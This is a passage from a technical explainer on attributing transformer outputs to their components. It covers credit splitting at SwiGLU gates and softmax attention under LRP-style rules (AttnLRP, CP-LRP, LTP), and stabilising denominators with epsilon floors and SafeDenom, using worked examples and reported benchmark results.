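| Half each | 2.64 | 2.64 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Weight 0.9 on the gate | 4.76 | 0.53 | −2.70 | −0.30 |
| In proportion to signed values | 1.96 | 3.33 | −85.6 | +82.7 |

The proportional rule looks reasonable when v = 3 but fails when v = −1.70, because the gate value of 1.76 and the up value then sum to only about 0.06, which makes their shares about +29 and −28. If the up value moves to −1.82, the activation changes only from −2.99 to −3.21, but both scores change sign, to about +97 and −100. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* tests this rule on LSTM gates as LRP-prop, which needed a far larger stabilising constant than the other rules. Those rules give the gate no credit, give each factor half, or divide the credit in proportion to absolute values.

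A more basic fault of the proportional rule than its instability is that it divides credit using the sum of the two factors, although the neuron multiplies them and their relative size is arbitrary. Doubling every weight in the neuron's up vector and halving every weight in its output vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but with v = −1.70 it changes the shares from +29 and −28 to about −1.1 and +2.1. Using absolute values prevents the cancellation but not this dependence on scale. Giving each factor a fixed share avoids both problems.

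Jantsch and colleagues use fixed weights in Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), which passes a vector backward through the network instead of a set of scores. The vector starts as the unembedding vector of the token to explain. At any point in the network, its dot product with what a component wrote is that component's score. Let t be the vector that reaches an MLP from above, and let o, w_u and w_g be one neuron's output, up and gate vectors. The neuron adds two pieces to t:

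μ_up · SiLU(a) · (o · t) · w_u

μ_gate · (SiLU(a)/a) · v · (o · t) · w_g

The method also scales both pieces by the frozen normalisation. On the gate path, SiLU(a)/a is the ratio from the identity rule. The dot product of either piece with the MLP's input is the neuron's whole contribution times that piece's weight μ, so the two weights must add up to 1. According to Jantsch and colleagues, this condition also prevents the explosive growth that the doubling would cause as the vector is passed back. By default, they give each piece a weight of one half. Averaging gradients along a straight line from a zero input gives the same equal split for a product of two linear factors.

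After the split, the gate's share of the credit still has to pass back through the activation function, where the choice of function matters again. The next table compares SiLU with a bare sigmoid when two contributions nearly cancel in the gate input. It uses the half split with an up value of 3 and sets the credit equal to the activation.

| Contributions to the gate input | Gate function | Activation | Credit to the two contributions |
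|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −9.9 | SiLU | 0.157 | +7.87 and −7.80 |
| +10 and −9.99 | SiLU | 0.015 | +7.54 and −7.53 |
| +10 and −9.9 | sigmoid | 1.575 | +78.7 and −78.0 |
| +10 and −9.99 | sigmoid | 1.508 | +754 and −753 |

When the sum shrinks tenfold, the scores grow about tenfold with the sigmoid but barely change with SiLU, even though the amplification factor rises from 199 to 1,999.

Stable scores can still be misleading. In the first row, the scores of −7.80 and +7.87 are nearly equal in size. But removing the −9.9 would open the gate fully and raise the activation from 0.16 to about 30, while removing the +10 would close the gate and lower the activation by only about 0.16. A linear rule cannot capture this asymmetry, which comes from SiLU's curvature between the actual and changed inputs.

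### Tests on image classifiers

Mehri and colleagues combine these corrections in LibraGrad, which changes a transformer's backward pass without changing its outputs. In the backward pass, it treats attention weights, the denominators of normalisation layers, and the smooth factor inside SiLU or GELU as constants. For SwiGLU, it also halves the gradient of the product.

They tested it on image classifiers by removing image patches, highest-scoring first, and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Their measure is 100 minus the area under the accuracy curve, so higher is better. On average over seven models, the corrections raised gradient times input from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 25.4 for a random order. They raised FullGrad+, which also adds up scores from every layer and from the biases, from 40.6 to 64.2.

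These averages do not isolate the gate. To isolate it, Mehri and colleagues switched off one correction at a time on EVA2-S, a small classifier with SwiGLU MLPs. For this test, they used FullGrad+ and the true image labels.

| Corrections in use | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 74.1 |
| All except the activation function | 74.0 |
| All except the SwiGLU half split | 69.8 |
| All except attention | 68.0 |
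| All except attention and normalisation | 63.6 |
| All except normalisation | 55.3 |
| None | 50.9 |

Leaving out the half split lowered the score by 5.7%, while the activation function made almost no difference. Mehri and colleagues explain the second result by saying that activation functions often operate where they are nearly flat or nearly linear. The formula for the total also suggests a small effect, since with an open gate, an unfrozen sigmoid adds at most 28% to the gate's part, or 14% of the neuron's credit after the half split.

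The effects in the table aren't additive. Leaving out only the normalisation correction did more damage than leaving out both it and the attention correction, so some uncorrected errors partly offset one another. The 5.7% is the effect of the half split in one model, with all the other corrections applied. It was measured against doubled credit, so it doesn't show whether half each is better than freezing the gate.

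A separate check on 100 images measured how far the scores' total was from the output. LibraGrad's version of FullGrad had an error of 0.0 on all seven models, while the uncorrected version averaged 11.0. AliLRP, an earlier set of LRP rules for transformers, was off by 1,233 on EVA2-S and by 8 to 139 on the other six. Rules that freeze the normalisation but leave products uncorrected would double the credit at every gated MLP, which may account for part of that error. AliLRP still ranked the patches of EVA2-S better than plain gradient times input, 48.0 to 32.3, even though gradient times input missed the total by only 8.9. A large conservation error can have little effect on a ranking if it inflates most of the scores by similar amounts.

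### Exact linear maps of a whole model

With every gate, attention weight and normalisation frozen, a language model without biases becomes one large linear map from its input embeddings to its output. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computed such maps explicitly for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. He wrote each operation as A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input, and held A(x) at its value from the forward pass. Differentiating the output then gives one matrix Jᵢ per input token. Each matrix multiplied by its token's embedding xᵢ gives one vector, and these vectors add up to the model's final output vector y:

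y = Σᵢ Jᵢ xᵢ

For Llama 3.2 3B, each Jᵢ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Computing these matrices for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds on one GPU.

In double precision, which carries about 16 significant digits, the relative error of this reconstruction was below 10⁻¹³. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the frozen version matched the output of Qwen 3 14B, but ordinary derivatives did not come close. Golden also found that a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the same prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the main input directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions to candidate next words such as "most" and "first".

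The tiny error confirms that the frozen model accounts for the whole output. It does not show that freezing the gate is the right way to assign credit, because other choices reconstruct the output equally well. In the neuron with gate input a = 2 and up value v = 3, freezing SiLU(a) at 1.76 gives an activation of 1.76 · v, which credits only the components that contributed to v. Freezing v and the sigmoid instead gives 2.64 · a, which credits only the components that contributed to a. Both equal 5.28, as does any weighted average of the two.

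The candidates give different results once the input changes. If a falls from 2 to 1 and v stays at 3, the true activation is 2.19. The map with the frozen gate still gives 5.28, the map with the frozen up value gives 2.64, and their average gives 3.96. If v changes instead, the map with the frozen gate is exact and the others are not. Golden says that his maps are accurate only at the input for which he computed them, not at nearby inputs.

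Freezing the gates also lets us trace contributions forward through an MLP. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for internal signals that reveal the relation between two entities in a text, such as parent and child. They took the vector that each attention head added to the residual stream and passed it through the next MLP, with the normalisation and gate values frozen from the real run. Freezing these values makes the MLP linear, so its output splits exactly among the heads. They trained linear classifiers on the heads' vectors from before the MLP and on those from after it, with five relations to choose from and five examples of each.

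In four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 89.7% to 91.1% with the heads' direct outputs and 88.4% to 90.9% with those outputs passed through the MLP. Popovič and Färber conclude that the extra step brought no improvement. But when they kept only what each head drew from the first entity's last token, accuracy in the smallest model rose from 65.0% before the MLP to 72.6% after it. These accuracies measure how useful the vectors are as features, so they are only indirect evidence about credit.

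### Why the gate opened

Freezing the gate gives components no credit for influencing the output by opening or closing it. Suppose one attention head supplies the whole gate input of 2, perhaps because it detects French text, and another supplies the whole up value of 3. With a frozen gate, the second head receives 5.28 and the first receives nothing, even though removing either head would make the neuron's activation zero.

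The half split gives each head 2.64, which correctly ranks them as equals but understates the effect of removing either one. Gradient times input gives 6.54 and 5.28, which is closer to the removal effects. No rule that conserves credit can match both removal effects, because they add up to 10.57, twice the activation. The removal effects of factors in a product overlap, and a rule that conserves credit has to divide that overlap between them.

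Jantsch and colleagues tested how much the gate's inputs matter in a real language model by varying the weights in LTP. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they held LTP's weights for attention constant and shifted the weight inside the MLPs from the up path to the gate path. They tested the rankings of components on completing sentences with the right one of two names, and the rankings of tokens on classifying film reviews. In each case they removed the highest-ranked items, then kept only those items, and measured the probability of the right answer. The score is the area under the curve for keeping items minus the area under the curve for removing them. It can exceed 100 because removing components that oppose the answer can raise its probability above the original level.

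| Weight on the gate path | Weight on the up path | Score for components | Score for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 144.4 | 32.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 148.6 | 38.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.7 | 38.3 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 45.0 | 26.2 |

The frozen gate (last row) did worst on both tasks. The best gate weight was 0.9 for components (score 153.4) and 0.6 for tokens (score 38.9). A method that ignores why gates opened evidently misses components that the model's output depended on, at least in this task.

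The case for a particular weight is weaker. Nothing in the derivation favours 0.9, and the optimum for components comes from a single task with templated sentences. Choosing the weight by this score and then reporting the same score would overstate the method's accuracy. Jantsch and colleagues keep an equal split as their default, which is close to the best value for tokens but far from it for components. They suggest adapting the weights to the task in future work.

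## Passing credit through attention

Credit that reaches an attention head can go back along three paths. The value path leads to whatever supplied the content the head copied, and the query and key paths lead to whatever determined where it copied from. The value path is linear when the attention weights are frozen. The query and key paths run through the softmax, which gives a positive weight to a score of zero, so they need a separate rule.

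### The value path

If a method freezes the weights α(q,s) at their values from the forward pass, the head's output is a plain sum over source positions. Let t be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit to explain. Position s then contributes

r(s) = α(q,s) · (xₛ W_V W_O) · t

Some methods send all the credit through the values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) names two, DAVE and the conservative propagation of Ali and colleagues (2022), usually called CP-LRP. Both hold the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed.

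These contributions can still nearly cancel, because some values point towards t and others away from it. If two positions contribute +5 and −4.95, the amplification factor is 199, the same as for +10 and −9.9. When the head receives credit equal to its own output of 0.05, the positions get stable scores of +5 and −4.95. But if a rule higher up gives the head a credit of 1, which is out of proportion to its output, the scores become +100 and −99, even with the weights frozen.

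Queries and keys receive no credit on this path. If a head copies the right name, the credit goes to the position of the name, and none goes to the earlier components that directed the head there. Freezing a SwiGLU gate similarly gives no credit to the components that determined the gate's value.

### Dividing an attention score

To credit those components, a method has to carry credit from the attention weights back to the scores, then divide each score among its contributors. With the query held fixed, a score is a sum of contributions from everything that earlier components wrote at the source position. The share rule would divide each contribution by the score, but the size of a single score has no meaning because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

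Suppose an attention head at the last token of a prompt attends to three tokens with scores of 0.1, −1.9 and −2.9. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. With a weight of 1 each, the tokens' values would add 2, 1 and −1 to the logit, so with the actual weights the head adds 1.76. The first token's score of 0.1 is the sum of +3 from component A and −2.9 from component B.

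The first token's weighted value adds 0.844 · 2 = 1.69. Suppose a method splits this equally between the value and the weight, and passes the weight's half, 0.844, back to the score unchanged, as the identity rule does. The share rule then gives A a credit of 30 · 0.844 = 25.3 and B −29 · 0.844 = −24.5.

Neither number can be an effect on this head, because its output is a weighted average of 2, 1 and −1 and so stays between −1 and 2 whatever the scores are. Removing A's contribution lowers the output by 0.97, and removing B's raises it by 0.22.

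Adding the same constant to all three scores changes the credits, even though the weights, the head's output and the effects of removing A or B stay the same. In a model without rotary positions, a bias vector in the key projection adds such a constant, because its dot product with the query is added to every score.

| Constant added to every score | First token's score | First token's weight | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to the constant |
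|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.844 | +25.3 | −24.5 | none |
| +5 | 5.1 | 0.844 | +0.50 | −0.48 | +0.83 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.844 | −25.3 | +24.5 | +1.69 |

With a constant of −0.1, the score is zero and the credits are undefined. The three rows describe models that behave identically, but the credits differ by a factor of fifty and in sign. None of this is due to noise. The modest credits in the second row are no more trustworthy than the others, since a different constant would change them.

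One way around the problem is to measure only how a component's contributions vary between source positions. To rank how strongly earlier components drive a head, Chen and colleagues take the standard deviation of each component's contributions to the scores. A component that adds the same amount everywhere correctly gets a strength of zero. But a standard deviation has no sign, so it can't show whether the component helped or hurt the output.

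### AttnLRP's softmax rule

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a signed rule that avoids dividing by an arbitrary number. They replace the softmax by its tangent at the actual scores. Let z₁, …, z_N be the scores at one query position and α₁, …, α_N the weights. The slope of αⱼ with respect to its own score zⱼ is αⱼ(1 − αⱼ), and with respect to any other score zᵢ it is −αⱼαᵢ. Multiplying each slope by its score and adding up gives

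αⱼ = αⱼ · (zⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ) + bⱼ

The first term is the linear part of the tangent, and bⱼ is whatever the linear part leaves over, which works out as αⱼ · (1 − zⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ). The method then divides the credit Rⱼ at each weight in proportion to these terms, with the weight αⱼ itself as the denominator. Score i receives zᵢ(1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ from its own weight and −αᵢzᵢRⱼ from every other weight j. Together that is

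R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (Rᵢ − αᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The rest of the credit goes to the bias terms bⱼ and is not propagated further. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that the softmax produces weights of 1/N even when all N scores are zero, so it acts like a layer with a built-in bias, and some of its output does not come from the scores.

The factor zᵢ in front makes the rule stable. When the share rule later divides R(zᵢ) by zᵢ, the two factors of zᵢ cancel, and each contribution to the score receives its own size times the bracket. In the three-token example, the brackets are 0.101, −0.043 and −0.058. A receives 3 · 0.101 = 0.30 and B receives −0.29, and adding 5 to every score changes neither. The brackets always sum to zero, so the amounts the added 5 receives at the three tokens (0.51, −0.22 and −0.29) also sum to zero.

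The credits have the same signs as the effects of removing A and B, but their sizes match less well because a tangent is accurate only for small changes. Even after we double the credits to undo the half split, A's credit is 0.61 compared with a real effect of 0.97, and B's is −0.59 compared with −0.22.

Earlier LRP variants enforced strict conservation at the softmax. Some used the identity rule, and Voita and colleagues (2021) used the tangent but spread the bias's credit evenly over the scores. Both choices can assign credit to a score of zero, and the next step divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues compared these two rules with AttnLRP and CP-LRP on LLaMA 2-7B, a language model from Meta, as it answered a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. Under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the tokens' credits stayed between −4 and 4. Under the other two rules, they reached about ±10¹⁵,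 and the heatmaps looked like random noise. Because amplification compounds, tripling the credit at each of the model's 32 layers would be enough to produce values this large (3³² ≈ 1.9 · 10¹⁵).

A method could also drop the bias and rescale the linear terms to account for the whole credit. The rescaling flips the sign of every score when the sum of those terms has the opposite sign to the weight.

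### Products of matrices

The head's output is a product of weights and values, so, as in a SwiGLU neuron, a method that applies the share rule to each factor in turn hands out the credit twice. AttnLRP gives each factor half. For channel p of the head's output O at position q,

R(α(q,s)) = Σₚ α(q,s) · vₛₚ / (2 · O_qp) · R(O_qp)

where vₛₚ is channel p of the value vector at s. The value receives the same terms, added up over the query positions q instead of the channels. AttnLRP splits the product of query and key in the same way.

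Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) had already proved that the unmodified rule breaks conservation in matrix products. As Achtibat and colleagues describe it, they fix this by dividing the credits of both factors by a sum of absolute values, so that the total is correct. This normalisation corrects the doubling but not the amplification inside a factor, because it multiplies all of that factor's scores by the same number, which leaves the ratio of positive to negative credit unchanged. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method also kept the identity rule at the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues left this method and that of Voita and colleagues out of their main comparison because both had been numerically unstable in preliminary experiments.

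Chefer and colleagues used these credits with gradients to weight the attention maps, rather than reading the credits off directly. In a later paper they dropped the LRP credits and kept only the positive products of gradients and attention weights. According to Achtibat and colleagues, this made the attributions more faithful in cross-attention layers, where one sequence attends to another. Keeping only positive products prevents cancellation from inflating the scores, but it also discards evidence against an answer.

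### Queries and keys in LTP

The method of Jantsch and colleagues, LTP, passes a target vector backward instead of scores, and its formulas show more directly what a query or a key receives credit for. Write vₛ for the value vector at s, v̄ for the head's weighted average of the values at query position q, and λ for the target vector at q after it has passed back through W_O. The central quantity is

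δ(q,s) = α(q,s) · (vₛ − v̄) · λ

This is the slope of the logit with respect to the attention score between q and s. Raising one score takes weight away from all the other positions, so it raises the logit only if the value at s contributes more to the logit than the head's current average. In the three-token example, the slopes are 0.203, −0.087 and −0.116. The third is negative because that token's value lowers the logit. The second is also negative because its token's value raises the logit by only 1, less than the current average of 1.76.

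The head then adds three pieces to the target vectors of the positions it read from:

- Values, at position s: μ_V · Σ_q α(q,s) · W_V λ
- Queries, at position q: μ_Q · Σₛ δ(q,s) · W_Q kₛ / √d
- Keys, at position s: μ_K · Σ_q δ(q,s) · W_K h_q / √d

Here kₛ is the key vector at s and h_q is the query vector at q. In models with rotary positions, the formulas also undo the rotation, and all three pieces include the scaling of the frozen normalisation. The formulas never divide by a score. The slopes δ sum to zero over s, so adding the same constant to every score has no net effect. The same is true in AttnLRP, from which Jantsch and colleagues took their treatment of the softmax. Their three weights μ sum to one. By default, the values get a half and the queries and keys get a quarter each, which matches the result of AttnLRP's two successive half splits.

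Credit is not always conserved here, even when the weights add up to one. In the example, the value piece accounts for its full half of the head's 1.76, or 0.88. The query and key pieces return the slopes times the scores, which add up to only 0.52, and half of that is 0.26. The head therefore passes on 1.14 of its 1.76, and the other 35% goes to the bias of the softmax.

Over a whole layer the loss is far smaller, since much of the credit bypasses the heads through the residual stream. On 200 prompts about simple facts, Jantsch and colleagues found that the biases absorbed about 2.3% per layer, with higher losses in late layers than in early ones. They call this a small proportion, but it adds up across layers. At the input embeddings, the normalised residual, which measures the gap between the sum of the scores and the logit, was 0.73. Their main test model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32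 layers, and 32 · 2.3% is 74%. The two figures are therefore consistent if each layer loses about 2.3% of the original logit, which would mean that roughly three quarters of the logit never reaches the tokens.

Gradient times input did worse, with a residual of 1.01, and the plain gradient had 6.59. A residual close to 1 is expected when scores add up to about zero, which tends to happen when a method takes ordinary gradients through the normalisation layers. LTP therefore comes closer to conservation than these gradient-based methods, but its token scores still cannot be read as percentages of the output. LTP loses only the credit that passes through queries and keys, so a token whose influence runs through several such steps loses more than a token whose value the last heads copied directly.

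### Do queries and keys deserve credit?

Achtibat and colleagues compared their rules with CP-LRP, which sends nothing through the softmax, and with other methods. For LLaMA 2-7B, they replaced tokens with a baseline value, once from highest to lowest relevance score and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For two other models, they measured how often the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer to a question about a text.

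| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first everywhere. Its lead over CP-LRP is widest on Mixtral, a model that routes each token to a few of several expert MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues connect this gap with the expert layers rather than with attention alone. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations of the rules of Ali and colleagues applied LRP only inside attention blocks and left out the MLPs' activation functions. A comparison with CP-LRP may therefore reflect several differences at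 once. On an image classifier, with the same noise-reducing rule in the linear layers of both methods, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP scored 6.06. For such models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters.

However, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on short texts in an independent test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masked one token at a time in film reviews and measured how much the logit of BERT, an older 12-layer model, changed. On SST, a set of short texts, the correlation between these changes and the token scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and only 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing the attention weights in only some layers helped most when those were the middle and later layers.

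The same study also removed tokens in order of their scores, as Achtibat and colleagues had done. On this test, AttnLRP scored slightly better than the other method on SST (0.83 to 0.79) but worse on IMDB (6.36 to 6.75), so the ranking of the two methods depends on the data and the measure. BERT is small by current standards, and You and colleagues did not test any of the larger models in the table.

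They suspect the tangent approximation, which can fail badly when the softmax is saturated. Suppose a component raises the first token's score to 10 while the other two scores are 0, with the same values of 2, 1 and −1 as before. The first token's weight is then 0.9999. Without that component, all three weights would be a third, and the head's output would fall from 2.00 to 0.67. But the softmax is almost flat near a weight of 1, so AttnLRP's rule gives the component a credit of only about 0.001. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that slopes can vanish, but answer that the value path inside attention still carries its half of the credit. That is true, but the credit goes to the copied token, not to the component that selected it. The identity rule would give the component a credit of 1.0, which is closer to the real effect of 1.33, but only by luck, since subtracting 10 from every score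 would leave that credit undefined.

You et al. also object to the half split, because its credits depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, splitting in half at each multiplication gives credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. Setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24. They tested this on an attention layer without a softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits, using two versions with identical weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated with the effects of removing single pixels (0.07 and −0.07).

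In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order, so this ambiguity can't arise. But the ambiguity shows that giving half the credit to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys reflects the order of the operations rather than a deeper principle. When Achtibat and colleagues treat several factors as a single product, their rule gives each factor an equal share, which would be 8 each for the three numbers.

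The right amount of credit for queries and keys may depend on whether the scores are used to rank tokens or components. On factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues varied how weight was split between the value and up paths and the query, key and gate paths. Token rankings were best with 50 to 70% of the weight on the value and up paths, while component rankings were best with only about 20% there. This fits the evidence from BERT, which concerns tokens only. A token that a head copies from gets credit through its value even if queries and keys get none, but a component that only directs a later head's attention can get credit only through that head's query or key.

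Researchers have also begun to use AttnLRP for more than explanation. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) adjusts a model's keys and values while it generates an answer, to shift more of the credit to the image or audio. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, this raised average accuracy on a test of whether an object is present from 79.8% to 87.9%. The credits evidently carry some usable information about where an answer came from. The result is weaker evidence for the softmax rule, because the adjustment would probably also help with any other score that tracks the model's use of the image.

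### Gated attention outputs

An attribution method can freeze the sigmoid gate that Qiu and colleagues placed after the weighted sum of values. Freezing the gate keeps the scores stable, but the method then gives no credit to whatever determined the gate's value.

If a method sends credit into the gate with the identity rule, the scores are as unstable as they are for any bare sigmoid. Suppose a head would add 2 to the logit without its gate, and the gate's input is the sum of +10 and −9.9. With a half split, 0.525 goes to the gate, and the two contributions to its input receive +52.5 and −52.0.

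AttnLRP's rule carries over to this case, because a sigmoid is a softmax over two scores, z and a fixed 0. With credit R on the first output and none on the second, the rule gives

R(z) = z · (1 − σ(z)) · R

Dividing this among the contributions cancels z again. They now receive +2.49 and −2.47, and the bias receives nearly all of the 0.525. The rule also has the same weakness as the tangent. At z = 5 the gate is 99% open, but the components that opened it together receive only about 3% of the gate's credit.

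The language models in the AttnLRP, CP-LRP and LTP tests described here, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1, Mixtral and Qwen3-4B, have no gates of this kind. These tests therefore can't show whether freezing the gate or using the tangent better predicts the effect of interventions in models with such gates, such as Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5.

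## Putting a floor under the denominator

One remedy is to keep the denominator from getting small, which Bach and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced the basic share rule. According to Anders and colleagues, LRP software often offers only the basic rule or this variant, although neither suits every network.

### The epsilon rule

The rule pushes the sum away from zero by a small positive constant ε:

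Rᵢ = rᵢ / (z + ε) · R if z ≥ 0

Rᵢ = rᵢ / (z − ε) · R if z < 0

For the earlier contributions of +10 and −9.9, with a credit of 1, setting ε = 0.1 doubles the denominator from 0.1 to 0.2, so the credits fall from +100 and −99 to +50 and −49.5. Setting ε = 0.000001 barely changes them, giving +99.999 and −98.999. In half precision, adding an ε that small leaves the denominator unchanged after rounding, because representable numbers near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart.

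The smaller value is the default in Zennit, the LRP library that Anders and colleagues describe. It prevents division by exactly zero, which would crash the program or fill the heatmap with undefined values, but it does almost nothing about near-cancellation. For each unit of credit received, the absolute credits passed back can still add up to (|r₁| + … + |rₙ|)/ε, which is about 20 million in this example.

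A larger ε reduces the total credit distributed. The shares now add up to |z| / (|z| + ε) instead of 1, and ε absorbs the rest. With ε = 0.1, half of the credit in the example disappears. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs all the credit.

The loss also compounds across layers, even where nothing cancels. If ε is a tenth of |z| at each of 12 layers, each layer passes on 91% of the credit it receives, and 32% of the original credit reaches the input.

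### Floors that depend on scale

The right ε depends on the size of the contributions. The three units below all have an amplification factor of 199 and would have the same shares without a floor.

| Contributions | Sum | Credits with ε = 0.1 | Net credit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1,000 and −990 | 10 | +99.0 and −98.0 | 1% |
| +10 and −9.9 | 0.1 | +50 and −49.5 | 50% |
| +0.1 and −0.099 | 0.001 | +0.99 and −0.98 | 99% |

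The same ε leaves the first unit almost unprotected and wipes out the net credit of the third. It also reduces the credit for small sums that have no cancellation. A unit that adds +0.1 and +0.05 loses 40% of its credit, although its plain shares were stable. The earlier rescaling of a SwiGLU neuron's up vector showed that the scale of these sums is partly arbitrary, so the effect of a fixed ε is too.

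One response is to scale the floor with the layer's outputs. Zennit has an option that multiplies ε by their root mean square, and its tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* uses it with ε = 0.1. If the root mean square is 5, the constant is 0.5 and the example's credits become +16.7 and −16.5. Rescaling the whole layer no longer changes the credits. However, the root mean square measures the typical size of the layer's sums, which is a poor guide to the contributions within any one of them. If the contributions to most sums nearly cancel, the root mean square is small, and so is the floor.

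Zennit can also clip the denominator, raising it to ε only if it is smaller. Clipping leaves larger sums unchanged, so they lose no credit. In the example, a clip at 0.1 would change nothing, because the sum is already 0.1.

All of these variants keep the sign of the sum, so the credits still jump when the sum crosses zero. With ε = 0.1, contributions of +9.901 and −9.9 receive credits of about +98 and −98. If the first contribution drops by 0.02%, to +9.899, the credits become about −98 and +98. The floor makes this jump smaller than it would otherwise be (between about +9,900 and −9,900), but that doesn't help a researcher who looks only at signs. The sign at exactly zero is a convention, and Zennit uses plus.

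Multiplying by z/(z² + ε²) instead of dividing by z would avoid the jump. The credits would then shrink smoothly to zero as the two sides approached a tie, and change sign there. The drawback is that a near-tie would receive almost no credit on either side.

### What went wrong on ResNet50

A user's June 2022 Zennit bug report, *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, shows how hard it is to choose a floor in practice. ResNet50 is an image classifier whose layers, like a transformer's, add their results to a running signal. For different images and combinations of LRP rules, the user's heatmaps concentrated nearly all the visible credit in a few spots. The user traced the spots to the denominators and found that the results depended on the exact function that kept the denominators away from zero.

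One rule in the report's code mistakenly adds a quarter of the layer's root mean square to every sum, whatever the sum's sign. This moves positive sums away from zero but can move negative ones towards it, creating the small denominators that the floor was meant to prevent. A sum of exactly minus a quarter of the root mean square becomes zero.

Another participant found a similar fault in the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Contributions of +4 and −5 sum to −1, but adding 25% to the positive one makes the sum zero. This is harmless in a plain ReLU network, where units with negative sums output zero and receive no credit. The participant argued that the rule does not fit ResNet's skip connections, and changed it to favour whichever sign the sum has. With this change, the total credit at the input stayed bounded in a small experiment.

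A Zennit developer noticed that VGG, a network without skip connections, needed a larger ε when the rule left out the biases, as the earlier formula for omitted biases predicts.

The developer concluded that "there is no global solution that could be implemented in Zennit" and offered users more control instead. Zennit's *Releases* page lists an improved stabiliser and a generalised gamma rule under version 0.5.0. The evidence is informal because the participants compared only a handful of images, largely by eye. One participant also attributed part of the pattern to the shortcuts that ResNet50 uses to shrink its images, and no floor would remove that part.

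The developer's debugging script is still a good example for other users. For every layer, it prints the sum of the credits and the difference between the largest and smallest. The sum shows whether a floor has absorbed credit. The difference is needed to detect amplification, which leaves the sum unchanged.

### How UNPACK traces credit

Chen and colleagues measure the floor against the contributions at each individual sum. Their method, UNPACK, needs one forward pass and no gradients. It works backward from a logit, or from the difference between two logits, as follows:

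1. It gives each component a starting credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit.
2. It divides an attention head's credit among source positions. Each position's contribution is its attention weight times the dot product of its value vector with a chosen direction. For an MLP, it divides the credit among neurons in the same way, with the activation in place of the attention weight.
3. It divides each position's or neuron's credit among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream there. For a neuron, it uses their contributions to the pre-activation. For a head, it can use their contributions to the key alone, or give a third of the credit each to the key, the query and the value.
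4. It treats each of those components as a new starting point and repeats steps 2 and 3.

Every step leads to an earlier layer, so all paths end at the token embeddings. A token's score is the total credit that arrives at its position. Chen and colleagues prefer the version that uses the attention layer's actual output at that position as the direction for heads in step 2. The simpler version uses the direction that raises the target logit.

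UNPACK ignores biases, so the denominators contain only the components' contributions. It also sends credit through attention scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Either choice can make the credit at a sum disproportionate to the sum's size, so the method needs some safeguard.

### SafeDenom

The safeguard replaces every denominator Σr by

SafeDenom = sign(Σr) · max(|Σr|, β · Σ|r|)

β is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.8. The denominator can never be smaller in size than β · Σ|r|. For each unit of credit received, the absolute values of the shares therefore add up to

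Σ|r| / |SafeDenom| ≤ Σ|r| / (β · Σ|r|) = 1/β

With β = 0.8, the total is at most 1.25, regardless of the scale of the contributions or how closely they cancel. The bound compounds slowly, so a path through 12 components with two divisions at each has an upper limit of 1.25²⁴, or about 212. Without a floor, an amplification factor of only 3 at each division would compound to 3²⁴, or about 280 billion.

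In the running example, Σ|r| is 19.9, so the denominator becomes 0.8 · 19.9 = 15.92. The credits are then +0.628 and −0.622, which sum to 0.006, so more than 99% of the net credit is lost.

Small changes that keep the sum positive now barely affect the credits. Raising the +10 to 10.05 gives +0.630 and −0.620, whereas the plain share rule would have cut both credits by a third. But lowering it to 9.85 still reverses the signs, giving −0.623 and +0.627. Like the epsilon rule, SafeDenom jumps when the sum crosses zero, but the jump is smaller.

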